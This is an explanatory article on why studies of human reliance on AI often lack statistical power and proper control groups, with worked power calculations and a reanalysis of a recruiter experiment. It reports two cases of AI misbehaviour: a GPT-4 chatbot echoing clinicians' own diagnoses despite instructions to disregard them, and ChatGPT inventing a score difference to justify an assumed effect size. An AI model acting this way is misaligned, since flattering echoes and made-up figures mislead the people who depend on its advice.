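# Why studies of human reliance on AI so often lack power and controls

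## What a study of reliance on AI measures

Studies of reliance on AI measure whether people adopt, reject or correct an AI system's output. The usual study gives participants problems with known answers and an AI's suggestion for each, then compares their final answers with the suggestions and the correct answers. In such studies, doctors have read scans, and online workers have assessed loan applications, estimated house prices and tried to identify fake reviews. The results matter because hospitals and courts that use AI often rely on a person to catch its mistakes.

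Reliance means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer or action. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending, after a bad experience with it, but still bases sentences on its scores because there is no alternative. A questionnaire would record the judge's distrust but miss the heavy reliance visible in the sentences.

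### One scan, eight outcomes

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, might first decide alone whether to call the woman back for more tests, then see an AI's suggestion, then make a final decision. The first decision, the AI's suggestion and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists all eight. The labels below follow the simplest scheme it describes, which compares the final decision with the AI's suggestion.

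| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the doctor | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The doctor ignored good advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor resisted bad advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the doctor | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Both agreed and were right | Appropriate reliance |
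| Right | Right | Wrong | The doctor dropped a shared right answer | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both made the same mistake | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The doctor dropped a shared mistake | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, though researchers have competing definitions of it.

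When the doctor and the AI agree from the start, the labels are a poor measure of the AI's influence. A doctor who missed the cancer before seeing the AI miss it too would very likely have missed it without the AI. In a pre-study with ten students, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that none of them changed their first answer when the advice matched it, and the main experiment then left out confirming advice.

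Radiologists can rely on AI too little as well as too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, which is a mistake when the two overlap.

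### Where the research comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two opposite failures, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) still builds on that distinction.

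Psychologists have separately studied how people take advice from other people. Their standard procedure is the judge-advisor system, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. One person, the judge, receives advice from another and makes the final decision. In many versions, the judge first gives an estimate alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that this closely resembles a person deciding with an AI's help, and AI researchers have borrowed the procedure with few changes.

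Machine learning brought the two lines of research together. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, and many researchers hoped that an explanation with each prediction would help users tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Tests of such explanations have often been inconclusive. The literature on reliance itself is recent. Eckhardt and colleagues found one article that met their criteria for 2018 and 31 for 2023.

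The borrowed procedure fits chatbots poorly. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), most research still examines a single prediction that the user accepts or overrides, whereas a chatbot can elaborate, answer objections and restate its position over many turns. A prose reply may also be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, or concern a life choice that has no agreed right answer. The table above requires one answer that is either right or wrong, so it has no row for a reply in which eight of ten sentences are true.

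### Answering before or after the advice

In a sequential design, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. Radiologists in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) each worked through 75 prostate cancer cases this way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a more elaborate laboratory version, in which participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, pass a check that they have read them, and make the prediction and rate their confidence again.

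With both answers on record, a researcher can count how often people switch. For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.25.

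A concurrent design shows the advice from the start and records one answer. This is closer to ordinary use. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default. Workplace software may also display a recommendation before users have formed a view. However, the design cannot show what the same person would have answered without the AI.

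Because of that gap, researchers can find over-reliance where there is none. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 90% of scans right, their errors are independent, and the doctor never looks at the AI's answers. On a yes-or-no question, they will both be right on 81% of scans and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. The doctor will be wrong on one in ten of the scans the AI gets wrong, and a researcher who has only the final answers would have to count each of those as over-reliance.

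In a well-known experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, *Augmentation or erosion?* gives 82.3% and 45.5%. The mammograms with right suggestions were different from those with wrong ones, and these figures include no unaided readings of the latter. Those 12 would have to be extraordinarily hard to account for a gap of 60 points, so the suggestions almost certainly influenced the readers, but these figures can't show exactly how much.

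The sequential design provides extra information, but people who have committed themselves to an answer may stick to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared both designs with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start (the concurrent group) and eight saw them only after answering (the sequential group). The sequential group gave 10,560 answers and changed 70 of them. When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent group reported it 71% of the time and the sequential group 65%. On the findings with the most dependable right answers, the concurrent group was correct in 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the sequential group in 66%, but with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

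Other comparisons are inconclusive. Of the earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, one found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, and another detected no difference. More recently, six radiologists in Milan read mammograms for which the researchers had secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before giving their own answer and 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since the second counts reversals of a correct first answer and the first may include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. Answering first probably reduces reliance on the AI a little, but the experiments are too small to show how much.

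When the adviser is a chatbot, a person's first answer can also change the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Some consulted it first, and others pasted in their own answers before it replied. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first and 3% of the time when the chatbot had, even though the model had been instructed to disregard the clinician's input. To get an independent second opinion, a researcher has to keep the first answer out of the conversation.

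Eckhardt and colleagues counted 36 articles with a sequential design and 35 with a concurrent one, and describe a tension between precision and realism. In the later and narrower review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. They selected studies that measure appropriate reliance, and several of the favoured measures require an initial answer from the participant.

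### What the statistics mean

**Randomisation** means assigning participants to treatments by chance. Doctors who choose to use an AI may be more enthusiastic or more careful than those who do not, and randomisation tends to spread such traits evenly across both groups, even those nobody thought to record. It does this reliably only when the numbers randomised are large. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five clinicians and ended with 27 people in one group and 43 in the other. One Boston hospital supplied 56% of the smaller group and 35% of the larger.

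A **control group** is a set of participants who differ from the treated group only in the thing being tested. In a study of how an AI's advice affects people, the control group works without the advice. If the study is testing the effect of an explanation, the control group gets the same advice without the explanation.

An **effect size** expresses how large a difference is. A common measure, d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If readers with AI average 80% correct and readers without it average 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same five-point gain gives a d of 0.2 and is much harder to detect.

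A **confidence interval** gives a range of effects compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who consulted the chatbot first scored 3.0 points higher than those who consulted it second, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes both no effect of order and a seven-point benefit from consulting the chatbot first.

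**Statistical power** is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it would probably have missed a true difference of three points. Fogliato and colleagues estimated their power at about 60% for a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, so about four in ten such studies would miss a true difference of that size.

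**Preregistration** is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, sample size and analysis, made before data collection. It lets readers tell a prediction from a pattern the researchers noticed afterwards. For example, Fogliato and colleagues found that showing the AI's flags first made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care, but they state that they ran this analysis because of what they saw in the results. The result is worth following up, but it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Agarwal and colleagues registered their radiology experiment publicly and posted their analysis plans, so anyone can compare the plans with the paper.

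### Four questions to ask of any study

A study of reliance on AI can be judged on whether the effect is real, whether the AI caused it, whether the measure means what the researchers take it to mean, and whether the result holds elsewhere. A study can pass on one of these and fail on another, as a small British experiment shows. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

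That is a drop from ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002, meaning that if nothing had changed between the two rounds, a drop at least this large would turn up in about two of every thousand such studies. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the study had only ten readers and the researchers call it a pilot.

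The cause is less certain, because every reader worked first without the AI and then with it. On the 14 healthy scans that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% in the first round and 39% in the second. If they had simply followed the flags, they would have done worse in the second round. Both this rise and the fall would be expected if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, for whatever reason. A control group that read the scans twice without AI would have shown how much of the fall was due to the AI.

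The share of cancers found among those the AI missed shows what happens when the AI fails, but not whether screening with AI finds more or fewer cancers overall. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, compares the experiment with one the same journal published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of specialists. The headlines suggested opposite conclusions, but both results can be true because a gain on the many scans an AI reads correctly can outweigh a loss on the few it gets wrong.

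The British result may not hold in a clinic. Of the 60 women, 40 had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28, proportions that no screening service would see. The designers chose them to observe enough errors, so the results show how readers respond to a wrong suggestion but not how often one misleads them in daily work. Much of the wider literature is even further from professional practice. Of the 71 articles that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed, 47 recruited their participants from online crowdwork marketplaces and nine used experts in the field.

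## Sample size: too few people and too few AI errors

Whether a study can detect a real effect amid the ordinary differences between people depends largely on how many people take part. Suppose researchers give n participants an AI's advice with an explanation and another n the same advice without one, then compare average scores. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, which is roughly how far it will be from the true effect because of chance differences between the groups.

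By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. A true effect lying exactly on that line would reach significance in only half of all studies, because estimates scatter to both sides of the truth. For 80% of studies to reach it, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors out. That makes 2.8 in total, the figure used by Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the usual rule:

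n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 392. The required sample size is inversely proportional to d², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

A study that puts the same people through both conditions needs fewer of them, since each person serves as their own comparison. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, the study needs 15.7 × (1 − r) / d² people in total. With r and d both at 0.5, that is 32 people instead of 126. The order of the conditions should vary between people, though, and it didn't in the British mammography experiment.

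The hard part is d, which researchers have to guess before they measure it. Some take it from an earlier study, and others choose the smallest effect they would care about. Gelman and Carlin warn that both methods tend to produce studies that are too small. An earlier study's estimate is often inflated, and the smallest effect worth caring about may still be larger than the true one.

### Why small studies exaggerate

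In a study with 30 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.2, the standard error is √(2/30), or 0.26, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. The study can therefore find a significant effect only if chance inflates the estimate to more than twice the true effect.

If a thousand teams ran this study, about 118 would find a significant benefit, three would find significant harm, and the other 879 would find nothing significant, so the power is about 12%. The significant estimates would average about 0.63, three times the true effect. This exaggeration can arise even if every team works honestly and competently, because journals and readers pay attention to the 121 significant results.

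Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below about 50%. Below about 10%, a significant result also has a serious chance of being in the wrong direction. A study with thousands of respondents can still be too small. Their main example had 2,972 and reported that attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference of well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from that sample would have had the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstated the effect about eightfold.

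The error also carries over to the next study. A team that reads about an effect of 0.63 and applies the rule will recruit 40 people per group, expecting 80% power. If the true effect is 0.2, the study has only about 14% power, and the team will probably report a failure to replicate.

### Comparing one effect with another

Many claims about reliance concern a difference between two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. An example is the claim that explanations help novices more than experts. Suppose half the participants are novices and half are experts, and half of each group gets the explanation. Researchers estimate the explanation's average effect by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, and the interaction by subtracting the experts' gain from the novices' gain. Each gain is based on only half the participants, and the errors in both affect the difference,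 so the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect.

Because the standard error doubles, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the total sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times. The table applies this to the sample sizes above.

| Average effect (d) | Total sample to detect it | For an interaction of the same size | For an interaction half the size |
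|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 504 | 2,016 |
| 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The sample needed to detect an interaction depends on how large the interaction is relative to the average effect. If an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 15 points and experts' by 5, the average effect and the interaction are both 10 points, and detecting the interaction takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. If the gains are 12.5 and 7.5, the interaction is only 5 points and takes sixteen times as many people. But if novices gain 20 points and experts gain nothing, the interaction is twice the average effect, and the original sample is enough for both. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes 12 types of interaction for this reason, and notes that interactions are often modest.

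In his 2018 blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power to detect its average effect has about 11% power to detect an interaction half that size. A team that recruits enough people for its main question usually has similarly low power to check whether the effect differs by expertise, age or confidence.

Researchers often find a significant gain among novices but not among experts and conclude that the two groups differ, which those results alone don't show. Suppose novices gain 8 points and experts 5, each with a standard error of 4. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 3 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is far from significant. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this error among the reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies seem to have worked.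 According to its planning rule, if a first study needed 100 people to find an effect, a study to show that some condition removes 70% of that effect needs 800.

### Four wrong suggestions each

Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the AI is wrong. If each participant judges 20 cases with an AI that is 80% accurate, each sees four wrong suggestions, so a person's measured over-reliance can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Someone who follows wrong advice 40% of the time has a 13% chance of following none of the four and an 18% chance of following at least three. Two people with the same tendency to follow wrong advice can therefore rank among the least and most over-reliant participants in the study.

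This noise raises the number of people a study needs. Suppose participants follow wrong advice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between people, and a team wants to detect a ten-point reduction. If the team could measure each person's rate perfectly, the effect size d would be 0.5 and it would need 63 people per group. With four wrong suggestions per person, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, d falls to 0.33, and the team needs 141 per group. If the AI is 95% accurate, each person sees only one wrong suggestion and the team needs 377 per group. Over-reliance therefore becomes harder to study as AI improves, unless researchers add cases or select more that the AI gets wrong.

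Several popular measures use even fewer observations. Raees and Papangelis list some that count only the cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. On a yes-or-no task, someone who is right 70% of the time alone will disagree with fewer than three of the four wrong suggestions on average. The number is lower if people and the AI find the same cases difficult. Participants who never disagree with the wrong suggestions can't be scored on resisting them.

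The 16 correct suggestions do little to make up for the small number of wrong ones. A good explanation should make people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject correct advice, so a test of it has to compare how people respond to both. Sixteen observations per person measure the response to correct advice fairly well, but there are still only four for wrong advice.

### Many answers from few people

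Fifty participants who each see four wrong suggestions produce 200 answers, and it is tempting to analyse them as 200 independent observations. They aren't independent, because someone who followed the first wrong suggestion is more likely than average to follow the next. The strength of this tendency is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With m answers each from n people, the effective number of independent answers is

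n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the example above, ρ is one sixth, so the 200 answers give as much information about people in general as 133 independent ones. A team that ignores this will find a significant difference between two identical groups about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

Adding trials soon stops helping, because the effective number of answers per person can't exceed 1/ρ, which is six here, however many each person gives. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output gave 10,560 answers in total. If the same correlation applied, those answers would provide about as much information about radiologists in general as 48 independent ones.

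The simplest fix is to calculate one over-reliance rate per person and compare those rates, which makes the person the unit of analysis. A multilevel model also fixes the problem by estimating the variation between people alongside the effect, and it works better when people face different numbers of wrong suggestions.

Test items cause a similar problem that extra participants cannot fix. Some wrong suggestions are easy to spot and others are very convincing, so an explanation may help a lot with one and not at all with another. Suppose it reduces over-reliance by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across wrong suggestions. If every participant sees the same four, the choice of those four alone contributes a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points. With ten thousand participants, the researchers would know the explanation's effect on those four very precisely, but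 they still couldn't be confident that it would help with other wrong suggestions.

A larger pool of items solves this without lengthening anyone's session. If each participant gets a random draw from 100 wrong suggestions, and enough people take part to cover them, the contribution from items falls to 1.5 points. But the items must be similar enough to combine. Alan Dix notes in *gaining power (4)* that tasks in user studies often differ so much that averaging across them is meaningless, and comparisons then have to stay within each task.

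### How many people studies recruit

Much of the research on reliance appears at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and several surveys have counted the sample sizes of its studies. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper from the 2014 conference. Among the 560 studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 people, the median was 18, and 70% had fewer than 30. Caine calculated that an experiment with 17 people who each work under two conditions has 49% power to detect a large effect. That figure matches an effect size (d) of about 0.5, which is conventionally considered medium. Power for a large effect (d = 0.8) would be about 87%, so Caine's figure is somewhat too pessimistic, but such studies would still mostly have missed smaller effects.

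More recent samples are somewhat larger. *Small, Medium, Large* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract statistics from the 1,692 quantitative CHI papers of 2019 to 2023, of which 599 reported usable effect sizes. In a manual check of 25 papers, the model missed about a third of the usable values but recorded none with the wrong size. The median sample was 50 for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons within the same people. A study that splits 50 people into two groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 or more.

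They also divided the effects in each research area into thirds and took the middle of each third as small, medium and large. The table gives their figures for comparisons between groups in the areas closest to AI reliance. The last column gives the sample size that the rule yields for the medium effect.

| Research area | Papers | Median sample | Small d | Medium d | Large d | People per group for the medium effect |
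|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing methodologies (includes AI) | 33 | 44 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 153 |
| Empirical studies of human-computer interaction | 155 | 65 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.04 | 85 |
| Collaborative and social computing | 41 | 195 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 81 |
| All areas | 359 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 81 |

A two-group study with the median sample for computing methodologies would have less than 20% power to detect that area's medium effect, compared with about 87% for the equivalent study in collaborative and social computing. Both estimates are rough, especially the first, which is based on only 33 papers. They are probably also too high, because the effects come from published papers. Across all areas, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, with a correlation of −0.29 between sample size and effect size. Selective publication of significant results would produce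 that pattern, though Ortloff and colleagues point out that some papers may have left out the effect sizes of their non-significant tests.

Few of these studies used a power analysis to choose their sample size. Ortloff and colleagues cite *Touchstone2 An Interactive Environment for Exploring Trade-offs in HCI Experiment Design* (Eiselmayer, Wacharamanotham and colleagues, 2019), which found that 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used power analysis. Among quantitative papers on usable security and privacy from 2020 and 2021, 8 of 74 did, according to the Behavioural Security and Privacy Group's *HotSoS 25 Presentation* (2025). A study without a power analysis may still have plenty of participants, but readers can't tell what size of effect it was designed to detect.

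The calculation is also easy to get wrong. *PowerMeter* (Martius, Struck and colleagues, 2026) gave a planning exercise to 60 students who had taken a research methods course. Of the 29 who used G*Power, the standard program, 14 entered every setting correctly. Students who used ChatGPT (with the older GPT-4o model) nearly always got the right settings, but the chatbot often assumed an effect of d = 0.5 and made up a difference in scores to justify it. That assumption gives a sample size of about 63 people per group, whatever the research question.

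Studies of reliance seem to have much larger samples. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which had 309 participants on average. Uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance, fall in between. Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 of them with researchers for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and the median sample was 110 participants.

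These numbers are compatible with Caine's 12, because Caine counted every study with human participants, including interviews and usability tests, and 70% of those studies took place in person. Excluding outliers, experiments that compared separate groups averaged 26 people in person and 236 remotely, while interview studies averaged 16 in person and 15 remotely. Twenty of the 22 studies in the appropriate-reliance review used lay people or crowdworkers, and large samples are much easier to recruit online.

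The 309 is also a mean, with a standard deviation of 274, so a few large studies probably pull it up. In Caine's data, before extreme values were removed, the mean was 4,119 and the median 18. If the 309 people in a whole study are divided among four versions of an interface, each group has 77, enough to detect an effect size of about 0.45. That is a respectable number for a simple comparison but far too few to test most interactions. The sample size also doesn't show how many wrong suggestions each person saw.

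### When a small sample is enough

Caine objects to reviewers who reject papers because the sample "feels" too small. On this view, no threshold separates valid samples from invalid ones, and each extra participant adds a little less information than the one before. This is right about the information in a study. Ten careful small studies can together provide as much information as a good large one if all are published regardless of their results. The argument is weaker when only significant results are published, because those studies share an upward bias that combining them won't remove.

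Unlike experiments, usability tests aim to discover what goes wrong, and common problems turn up quickly. If a confusing warning trips up 30% of users, a test with five people has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. The expert recommendations Caine collected therefore range from about four to ten participants. Interviewers can likewise stop at saturation, when further interviews bring up nothing new.

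The defence holds for claims that something happens, such as that some doctors dismiss an alert because it looks like an advertisement, but not for claims about how often it happens. If none of 12 participants falls for a wrong suggestion, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

Close observation can also justify a small sample. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) discusses studies in which researchers learn how an AI helps people by watching them attempt laboratory work with it. It argues that statistical power matters less in this descriptive work than in testing a hypothesis, but concedes that a larger study is more likely to capture the important interactions. That seems fair, as long as nobody later quotes the difference between two small groups as an estimate of the AI's effect.

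A study can detect a very large effect with few people, and by the sample-size rule, ten per group are enough for a d of about 1.25. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five participants tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without AI agents, and the agents produced a statistically significant benefit. The sample was too small to test whether the agents helped more in some fields than in others. The participants also co-wrote the paper, so adding more people from the same team would have done little to show that the result applies elsewhere.

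Researchers who study experts often argue that a few people with many trials each can provide precise estimates. This is true for estimates about those individuals. If a radiologist sees 100 wrong suggestions and follows 40, the standard error of the measured over-reliance rate is about 5 percentage points. With only four wrong suggestions, it would be about 24 points at the same rate. A hospital that wants to know whether its three radiologists can catch a particular system's errors should test those three at length.

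The argument weakens when the claim is about radiologists in general. In the earlier example, individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. If ten people each see 100 wrong suggestions, their average has a standard error of 6.5 points. If a hundred people each see ten, the total is still a thousand answers, but the standard error falls to 2.4 points. Many trials can replace many people only if people respond in much the same way, which may be true of basic perception but is a poor assumption about reliance on AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong.

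Sometimes there are no more experts to recruit. For that case, Caine describes the sensible practice of reporting both the sample size a power analysis called for and the size achieved, and explaining the gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI, similarly asks evaluators to state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. For a study of over-reliance, that statement should include the number of wrong suggestions each person saw.

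## Which comparison groups each claim needs

A large sample does not help if a study compares the wrong groups. Suppose people working with an AI get 78% of cases right. Researchers need to know how people do alone to tell whether the AI helped, and how the AI does alone to tell whether the people helped. If people alone get 70% and the AI alone gets 85%, the AI raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the combination was 7 points less accurate than the AI alone.

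| Claim | Comparison it needs | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI helps people | People working alone | The cases were easy, or the people were good at them |
| People add value to the AI | The AI working alone | The AI would have done as well or better without them |
| People and AI together beat either alone (complementarity) | Both of the above | The team beat only the weaker partner |
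| This explanation or warning helps | The same advice without it | The advice had the effect |
| AI causes this, rather than any help | Another aid, such as a search engine, a worked solution or a human adviser | Any decent help would have done the same |
| The advice works, rather than the belief in AI | Sham AI, or the same advice under another label | People tried harder or felt surer because they expected AI to help |

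The comparison has to use the AI's accuracy on the same cases that the participants judged. Its advertised accuracy can't be used instead, because researchers often pick cases that the AI gets wrong, as they did for the British mammography experiment.

An explanation takes time to read, and the pause may make people reconsider, regardless of what the text says. In tests of explanations, a third group that reads something equally long but uninformative would show whether the content matters.

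A claim that AI in particular causes an effect needs a comparison with another aid, which is easy to forget. Suppose students score 60 on a test after practising with a chatbot, 60 after practising with printed worked solutions, and 70 after practising unaided. Without the printed-solutions group, the study would seem to show that AI harms learning. With it, the study shows that the harm came from having the answers to hand, so banning chatbots would do little good unless the solutions were banned too. People also follow wrong advice from colleagues, so a researcher who wants to attribute over-reliance to something special about machines needs a comparison group that receives the same wrong advice presented as coming from a person.

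The size of the measured effect also depends on what aid the control group has. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups that had only internet search or other non-AI tools, and others that could consult human experts or use different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so Copilot's measured benefit depends on which older tools the control group keeps. In a study of whether a chatbot helps people misuse biology, a search engine is the obvious comparison, because anyone can already use one.

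### The recruiter experiment

One well-known experiment shows how much a missing comparison can matter. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision could be scored as right or wrong. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

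Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI. The other three each had an AI with a different accuracy: right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Their instructions described this accuracy. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

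The table adds the paper's estimated differences to the average of the group without AI.

| AI provided | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that firms may get better decisions by giving people a weaker AI, because people are tempted to stop paying attention when the AI is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI were one point more accurate, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for the claim comes from a measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, where decisions made with extreme confidence score 10 if right and 1 if wrong. On this measure, recruiters with the weaker AI were ahead by 0.21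 points, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on the statistical controls.

These analyses compare the recruiters with one another, whereas Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compared them with the AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI did about as well as it would have done alone. Recruiters with the stronger AI did almost 11 points worse than it would have done alone, so if anything, they relied on it too little. On these numbers, a firm should use the stronger AI and take the recruiters out of the task.

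How often recruiters followed the AI supports this reading. They overrode the stronger AI on 26% of applications, and the reported accuracies imply that only about three in ten of those overrides were right. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was more than 99% accurate, yet they overrode it on 15% of applications and were wrong every time. Recruiters with the weaker AI overrode it on 47% of applications, and about half of those overrides were right. The 47% rate deserves some caution because it is oddly high. Recruiters of the same accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have disagreed with it on only about 37% of applications.

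Collins could not check whether the AI alone would also outscore the recruiters who used it on the confidence measure, but the scoring rule allows a rough estimate. An AI that is right 85% of the time and always claims extreme confidence would average 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 1, or 8.65. The recruiters who used it averaged about 7.2. The weaker AI would average 7.75 alone, and the recruiters who used it averaged 7.4. The measure is also flawed, because anyone who is right more often than not can raise their score by always claiming to be extremely confident. The weaker AI's recruiters may have scored higher because they claimed more confidence, and the experiment's main positive result on decision quality depends on this measure.

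The finding that people work differently with different AIs still holds. Recruiters spent 30 seconds on each application with the weaker AI and 19 with the stronger one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But recruiters without any AI spent 20 seconds, so there is little sign that the stronger AI made people less attentive. The weaker AI slowed people down without making them detectably more accurate than the group with the stronger AI. In *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but in the paper they were two points more accurate, though that difference isn't significant either.

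It is unclear why the recruiters slowed down, because the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the stronger AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. Pairing each description with each AI would separate the effect of an AI's quality from the effect of what people hear about it.

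Dell'Acqua also says that the weaker AI mostly benefited experienced recruiters. Their accuracy rose by 3.1 points with it, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters, but this 2.7-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

The experiment is based on a mathematical model in which a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. Under that assumption, an AI good enough to discourage effort can make decisions worse. But the recruiters who worked alone were wrong 28% of the time, so in this task their judgement was less accurate than the stronger AI's recommendations. Dell'Acqua presents the assumption as a simplification and argues that the tension between AI quality and human effort would remain in a more realistic model. That is plausible where people know something the AI doesn't, such as how a candidate behaved in an interview. Collins's advice to remove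 the human is for simple prediction tasks and shouldn't be applied where people have such knowledge.

### Sham AI and the placebo effect

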